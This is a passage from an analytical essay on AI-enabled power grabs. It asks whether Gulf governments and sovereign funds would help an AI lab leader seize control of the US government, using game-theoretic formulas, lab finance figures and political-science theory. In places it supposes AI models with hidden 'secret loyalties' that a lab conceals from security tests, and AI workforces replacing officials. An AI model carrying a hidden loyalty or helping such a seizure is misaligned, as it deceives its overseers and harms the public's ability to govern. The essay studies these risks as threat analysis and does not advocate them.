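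That answers the fear of expropriation well in ordinary times. But Soliman also expects the Gulf to gain autonomy over time, through open-source models, cheap energy and careful investment, until no single foreign power can fully control its access. If he is right, the lock-in will weaken as the data centres become large enough to matter. The argument also leaves out what Abu Dhabi would do for an American lab leader who could keep it supplied with chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute raised a more basic doubt, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that being a great partner against Iran doesn't prove that the UAE can keep a data centre secure.

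### A lab leader against the American government

If the head of OpenAI tried to seize power while the president, Congress and the armed forces all opposed him, the UAE's dependence on Washington would clearly favour restraint. By helping him, the UAE would risk its chips as well as its air defences, which he couldn't replace. Abu Dhabi could also cut the power to OpenAI's machines at Stargate UAE, which no ordinary shareholder could do. It would have little reason to refuse if the American government asked.

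Shutting down Stargate UAE might not hurt OpenAI much if only the first phase were running. That phase is 200 megawatts, or 2.5% of the eight gigawatts that OpenAI has arranged to lease from SoftBank's subsidiaries, although most of that capacity is still only planned. Losing the finished one-gigawatt site would hurt more, especially if the authorities had already shut OpenAI's American sites.

A government that depends on Washington has more reason to obey its requests than to volunteer information, because Washington can't punish it for withholding information if it never finds out. Abu Dhabi is also starting to depend on the labs. In November 2026 its state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's software to coordinate production and sales, and Sam Altman met the crown prince, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A lab leader could threaten to withdraw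 the software, but ADNOC has operated without it before, whereas the UAE has no quick substitute for American interceptors.

Qatar would have the least freedom to defy Washington, because the largest American base in the Middle East is on its territory. Saudi Arabia would have a little more, because it has a pact with Pakistan and because the Chinese company Huawei has run a cloud business in the kingdom since 2023. Saudi Arabia's closest links are with Elon Musk's companies rather than OpenAI, so it would face its hardest choice if Musk led the power grab.

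All this assumes that the government looks likely to survive. A ruler who expected the lab leader to control the White House within days would also expect to need that leader's approval for the next shipment of interceptors, and so would have less reason to side with the government.

### A lab leader working with the president

If the president is behind the attempt, Gulf governments' dependence on Washington becomes a reason to help. He appoints the officials who decide on chip exports, commands the American forces in the Gulf and can hold up arms sales. He could also offer favours, such as having BIS renew G42's permission before April 2027 or let Humain import chips without a licence.

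A lab leader's request might look like ordinary business, such as storing a copy of a new model at G42's site in Abu Dhabi. If an American court ordered OpenAI to stop using the model, American marshals couldn't enter the site to enforce the order.

If one of the plotters were in the White House, Gulf governments would also lose their easiest way of stopping the plot, which is to warn the White House.

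The Iran war is the closest recent example of a Gulf state going along with a president whose plans it had opposed. The UAE argued against the war but ended up fighting in it, and Washington then gave it better access to chips. Iran's attacks gave the UAE a strong reason of its own to fight, so the episode doesn't show that it joined to please Trump. But it suggests that an ally within range of Iranian missiles can find it hard to stay out of a president's plans.

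Gulf rulers would have one good reason to resist. A government that can't get what it wants from one president can now wait for the next. Emirati officials lobbied for chips during the last two years of the Biden administration and got them under Trump. A president who never left office, and who had far better AI than anyone else, could demand more in return for his protection whenever he liked. But rulers who need missile interceptors immediately may not be able to act on that long-term fear.

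Qatar is especially exposed in this case, because the American promise to protect it is an executive order that the president can cancel alone. Saudi Arabia's chip licence is easier to withdraw than the UAE's listed status, but the Saudis have invested less in the American labs and so have less to lose. Japan's treaty would legally remain in force after a quarrel with one president, and its government answers to voters who might object to recognising an unlawful regime. SoftBank would probably follow whatever instructions American officials and courts could enforce.

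### A divided government

The outcome might also be unclear for days or weeks. The president and a lab leader might be on one side, with Congress, the courts and part of the armed forces on the other. Gulf governments would then receive conflicting instructions from people who all claimed to speak for the United States.

Officials in Washington already disagree about chips. In November 2026 Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly opposed it, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. Trump reportedly consulted Musk, a lab leader, beforehand. Although BIS is part of Lutnick's department, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its November rule on data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For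 Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These are ordinary policy disputes, but they suggest that in a crisis a Gulf ruler might not know which official's promise of chips to believe.

Suppose a government would lose D if it backed the losing side and N if it stayed neutral, whoever won, and would lose nothing if it backed the winner. If the stronger side has a chance q of winning, backing it is better than neutrality when

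(1 − q) × D < N, or q > 1 − N/D.

If neutrality would hurt a Gulf government a quarter as much as backing the loser, the government should wait until one side is more than 75% likely to win. If neutrality would hurt only a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 90%. If it would hurt more than half as much, the government should back the stronger side immediately. Dependence on Washington makes backing the loser more harmful, so it usually favours waiting. It would favour an early choice only if both sides threatened to punish neutrality severely.

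Gulf governments would probably say little in the first days and congratulate the winner later, much as Saudi Arabia did in Egypt. Rulers would probably watch the American armed forces more closely than Congress or the courts, because they might need air defence within hours but new chips only within months. These incentives favour the lawful side only if it is also the stronger one.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar could stay neutral more easily than the UAE, as long as their own data centres for American labs remained unfinished. Once Stargate UAE is running, Abu Dhabi would have to decide whether to leave OpenAI's machines on. Cutting the power would hurt whichever side OpenAI's executives had joined. The safest course would be to keep the machines running and call it honouring a contract, but that would help the executives' side.

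## Whether a lab leader would need them and keep a bargain

A Gulf government willing to join a power grab would still have to agree terms with the lab leader. The leader would have to need something the government could supply, and the government would have to believe that he would keep his side of the bargain after he had won.

### How much the labs need outside money

Anthropic has little need for its Gulf shareholders. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to thezvi. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The business had also begun to bring in more cash than it spent, with a surplus of about $3.45 billion in the first half of the year (Tully, *Anthropic's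 S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

Anthropic itself then sold about 956 million shares in its listing, worth $79 billion at the offer price, and gave the underwriters an option to buy another 147 million, worth about $12 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The underwriters appear to have used the whole option, since the completed offering came to 1.127 billion shares. WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports plans for a further $26 billion of private placements with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Together with the June reserves, these sums come to roughly $250 billion before fees and later spending.

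Anthropic has agreed to spend several times that amount. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports possible payments of another $150 billion to $175 billion outside that total. But the bills are spread over almost two decades. According to Business Today, a little over $70 billion falls due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Anthropic's reserves could cover the first year's bills more than three times over, even if it earned nothing.

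The later years look harder to fund. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $68 billion a year. If growth stalled, the company would need more capital, but it could sell shares or bonds to thousands of buyers, so MGX's refusal to buy would hardly matter.

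OpenAI is in a weaker position. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* reports that an earlier company presentation forecast a total of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, OpenAI will need about $193 billion for 2028 to 2030.

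**The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI**

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.7bn at the end of June 2026, before the listing | Over $100bn at the end of September 2026 |
| Cash flow | $3.45bn surplus in the first half of 2026 | $45bn deficit forecast for 2026 |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567m | About $13.5bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $895bn committed, some of it due as late as 2045 | About $856bn of spending forecast by the end of 2030 |
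| Main ways to raise money | Listed shares and bonds | Private rounds and loans, with a listing planned for 2027 |

OpenAI also has fewer alternative sources of funding. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) reports that it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. A refusal to invest would therefore hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, but not quickly. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion in reserve at the end of September. At the burn rate forecast for 2027, about $3.3 billion a month, $100 billion would last two and a half years. Leaders who expected to take power within six months could ignore a threat to withhold the next funding round.

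Some plots would use up the money faster. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. If its leaders kept their best model off the market and lost a third of that revenue while costs stayed the same, it would burn $75 billion that year, and $100 billion would last 16 months. So if a plot based on exclusive access took more than a year to prepare, it would give investors more leverage than one based on a secret loyalty.

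MGX's yearly budget would cover less than a fifth of the $56 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn each year on average. The Gulf's sovereign funds together could cover the $278 billion total with less than 5% of their assets, but only if several rival governments agreed to pay.

A refusal to invest might do more harm as a signal than through the loss of the money itself. In late 2026 OpenAI pressed its existing investors hard to put in more, Tom's Hardware reports, and still had only about $15 billion of the $20 billion it wanted. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) adds that some advisers had never seen so little interest from wealthy private clients. If MGX stopped investing after joining round after round, other investors would wonder what it knew. This pressure will weaken if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, as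 it now plans. It is weaker still at SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed.

### Why the promise might not hold

If a lab leader does want a Gulf government's help and offers a reward for it, the government helps first, with money, compute or silence, while he is still weak. By the time he owes the reward, he has taken power. He already has what he wanted, and he controls the courts and police that might have enforced the bargain. He may keep his word, but nothing compels him to. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that it is hard to trust a promise its maker will be able to break once he has gained power.

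James Fearon made the idea central to the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may fail if one is growing stronger, because that state can't bind itself to keep offering the same terms.

For example, suppose two states divide 100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning this year but only 10% from next year, and a war costs it 10. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most 100 this year. Next year the rival will need to offer only 10 for the remaining two years, because the declining state could expect no more from fighting then (0.1 × 200 − 10). Peace is therefore worth at most 110, so the declining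 state attacks. The rival would gladly promise it another 40 to prevent the war, but would have no reason to pay once the danger had passed.

An investor dealing with a lab leader is in the position of Fearon's declining state. The closest it can come to attacking early is to report the plot while somebody can still act. Fearon's argument therefore gives the investor a reason to restrain the leader as well as to distrust him. But the investor would have to see the shift in power coming, and a plotter would try to hide it.

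In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. The elites could have promised to share their wealth instead, but the poor had reason to doubt a promise that could be broken once the unrest passed. The vote gave the poor some lasting power, which made later redistribution believable. By the same reasoning, a Gulf government should ask a lab leader for a share of power instead of a promise. But a lab leader has much less reason to agree than those elites had, since Abu Dhabi can't threaten him with a revolution.

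Milan Svolik argues in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that no independent authority enforces agreements between a dictator and his allies, so the allies' main protection is the threat to overthrow him if he cheats them. The threat is real, since insiders removed about two-thirds of the authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. But the allies often can't tell whether he is quietly taking more than his share, and if he gets far enough ahead, he no longer has to fear them.

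A foreign investor has even less protection than Svolik's insiders. It commands no troops in Washington and would have trouble organising anyone who did. If loyal AI systems had replaced the officers and officials who might turn on the new ruler, insiders would lose their protection too. These theories concern wars, revolutions and ordinary dictatorships, so they can't be used to estimate how often a lab leader would cheat, but they do explain why his sincerity when he made the promise would matter little.

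The best reason to expect a lab leader to keep the bargain after taking power is that he might need his partner again. As ruler of the United States, he could still want Gulf investment, oil and military bases, and he would want other governments to believe his next offer. He would keep the bargain if continued friendship with the Gulf were worth more to him than the reward he had promised. That is plausible if he governed a country much like today's United States, but less so if his AI had made him rich and given him an overwhelming military advantage.

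### What a doubtful promise is worth

The earlier break-even reward of about $107 billion, for a fund with $20 billion in each of three labs, assumed that the winners would pay. If they keep their promise only half the time, and a broken promise pays nothing, the reward has to double to about $213 billion. In general, with stakes of S in each of n labs, a chance of success p and a chance k that the winners keep their word, the promised reward must be at least

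S × (1/p + n − 1) ÷ k.

**Reward the fund would need, by chance that the winners pay**

| Chance that they pay | 30% chance of success | 60% chance of success | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $107bn | $73bn | $62bn |
| 75% | $142bn | $98bn | $83bn |
| 50% | $213bn | $147bn | $124bn |
| 25% | $427bn | $293bn | $249bn |

Even a plot that is very likely to succeed is unattractive if the fund doubts it will be paid. At a 90% chance of success and a 25% chance of payment, the fund needs a promised reward of more than twelve times its stake in the plotters' lab. A ruler who broke his promise might still let the fund keep its shares, which would slightly lower the reward it needs. If those shares were worth $20 billion, the reward needed at a 30% chance of success and a 50% chance of payment would fall from $213 billion to $193 billion.

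The table assumes a fixed chance of payment, but a leader has more to gain by breaking a larger promise. Suppose he would pay a promised X billion dollars with probability 100/(100 + X). He would keep a promise of $100 billion half the time and a promise of $300 billion a quarter of the time. The average payment would be less than $100 billion however much he promised, so no promise would be enough for the fund. The formula is invented, but it shows that a bargain can be impossible even when the leader can promise any sum.

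A government might accept a smaller reward than a fund would, but it would have more trouble collecting the kind it wanted, a security guarantee. The guarantee would have to last for years and the new ruler could cancel it at any time, whereas money or chips are hard to take back once delivered.

### Ways of securing the bargain

The partners could try to make the promise enforceable, most obviously through the Gulf data centres described earlier, because a host can switch off machines that the leader needs. Abu Dhabi would have leverage during the attempt if the leader had nowhere else to run his AI. It would have much less afterwards, when the reward fell due, because he would then control the data centres in America, the supply of new chips and the American forces in the Gulf.

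Staged payments work well in ordinary business because each side can check that the other has delivered before handing over more. But in a power grab, the leader gets most of what he wants in one step, when he takes control of the state. He can't deliver government favours before then, and afterwards he may not need the investor's next instalment. An investor that expects him to cheat at that point has less reason to pay the earlier instalments.

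Paying the fund in advance would take much less money than promising to pay it later. In the example, the fund expects $28 billion if it goes along with the plot, even if the winners give it nothing, and $60 billion if nobody attempts one. An advance of $32 billion would make up the difference, provided the fund kept it whether or not the plot succeeded. That is about a seventh of the $213 billion the fund would need if it were offered a promise it only half believed. But OpenAI shares would be a poor advance, since they could become worthless if the plot failed, and $32 billion in cash would be nearly a third of OpenAI's reserves. Auditors would probably ask what the payment was for. The fund could also take the money and report the plot anyway.

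Shared guilt might prevent that. If each side holds evidence of the other's part in the plot, neither can easily go to the authorities. Thomas Schelling described a similar bond in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears the victim will identify him might let the victim go in return for blackmail material. Such evidence works well to keep partners silent before and during an attempt. It does little to make the leader keep the bargain afterwards, because he no longer has to fear a prosecutor whom he appoints. Shared guilt also makes the plot more dangerous for everyone else, since an investor that changed its mind would find it harder to confess.

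An AI system loyal to both partners is the only one of these devices that could, in principle, still work after the seizure. If the new ruler needed that system to run his army and ministries, and it refused to let him break the agreement, he would have to pay. In practice, the investor would have to trust the lab that built it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a lab could hide an AI's loyalty from an army's security tests, and a foreign fund would probably be easier to deceive than an army. The leader might also retrain or replace the system once he was secure. It is also unclear why he would accept an AI that could refuse him, since much of the appeal of an AI workforce is its obedience.

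### The cost of telling a partner

A lab leader who asks for help has to reveal at least part of the plot, and anyone who hears of it may report him. Suppose that each person told has a 5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, and that one report is enough to stop the plot. The chance that nobody reports him is then about 86% (0.95³) if three people are told and about 60% if ten are.

Telling ten people about the plot would cut its chance of success from 30% to 18%, because any of them might report it. Their help would be worth that risk only if it raised the chance of success, assuming nobody reported the plot, from 30% to more than 50%. Money from a fund would rarely make that much difference to a lab that already had two years' cash. The drop to 18% would also raise the reward the investor would need from $107 billion to about $151 billion, or to $302 billion if the winners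 keep their word only half the time.

The Gulf monarchies may be better than most partners at keeping a plot secret. A few members of a ruling family could decide to join without consulting a board or a parliament, whereas SoftBank would probably have to involve lawyers, directors and perhaps lenders. But Abu Dhabi would also have an unusually strong incentive to reveal the plot to Washington. It could expect chips or missile interceptors in return, which the American government could deliver at once, while any reward the lab leader promised would depend on the plot succeeding.

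A lab leader could get money for a power grab from MGX and SoftBank without telling them about the plan. Both already invest in OpenAI for commercial reasons, and the same chips can train a commercial model or a secretly disloyal one. If he describes the spending as research, he owes them no share of power and gives them nothing to report. An ordinary request for compute in Abu Dhabi might also succeed without an explanation. He would have to confide in a partner only if he needed something that no innocent investor would supply, such as a promise of refuge or a refusal to obey an American court.

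### Early and late support

Most of these obstacles disappear once a plot has succeeded. There is no secret left to protect, and a supporter no longer risks ending up on the losing side. The fund in the example has already lost its stakes in the two rival labs, so almost any reward would leave it better off, even one worth less than the $60 billion it started with.

The new ruler might also be short of allies. In the first days, army officers, banks and foreign governments would still be deciding whether to treat his government as lawful, and recognition by several states could influence them. A Gulf government could announce its recognition on the same day that he renewed its chip licences, so neither side would have to wait long for the other to act. It could also hold something back for later, such as new investment or a state visit. The ruler could still cheat, but each side would have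 less at stake at any one time.

Late supporters would probably get less for their help, because many governments can offer recognition and it loses value with each one that does. A Gulf ruler who was confident of the outcome might therefore hurry to be among the first, as Saudi Arabia's king did in Egypt in 2013. If the winner's AI were so far ahead that nobody could challenge him, he might give nothing in return for recognition, and the Gulf states might grant it simply to avoid his anger.

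Joining late is therefore much more likely than joining early. This is only partly reassuring, because the prospect of late support could encourage a plot that no Gulf government had heard of. A lab leader who expected the Saudi and Emirati governments to recognise him within a week of taking power could plan on that recognition without promising them anything. They could discourage him only by convincing him beforehand that they would refuse.
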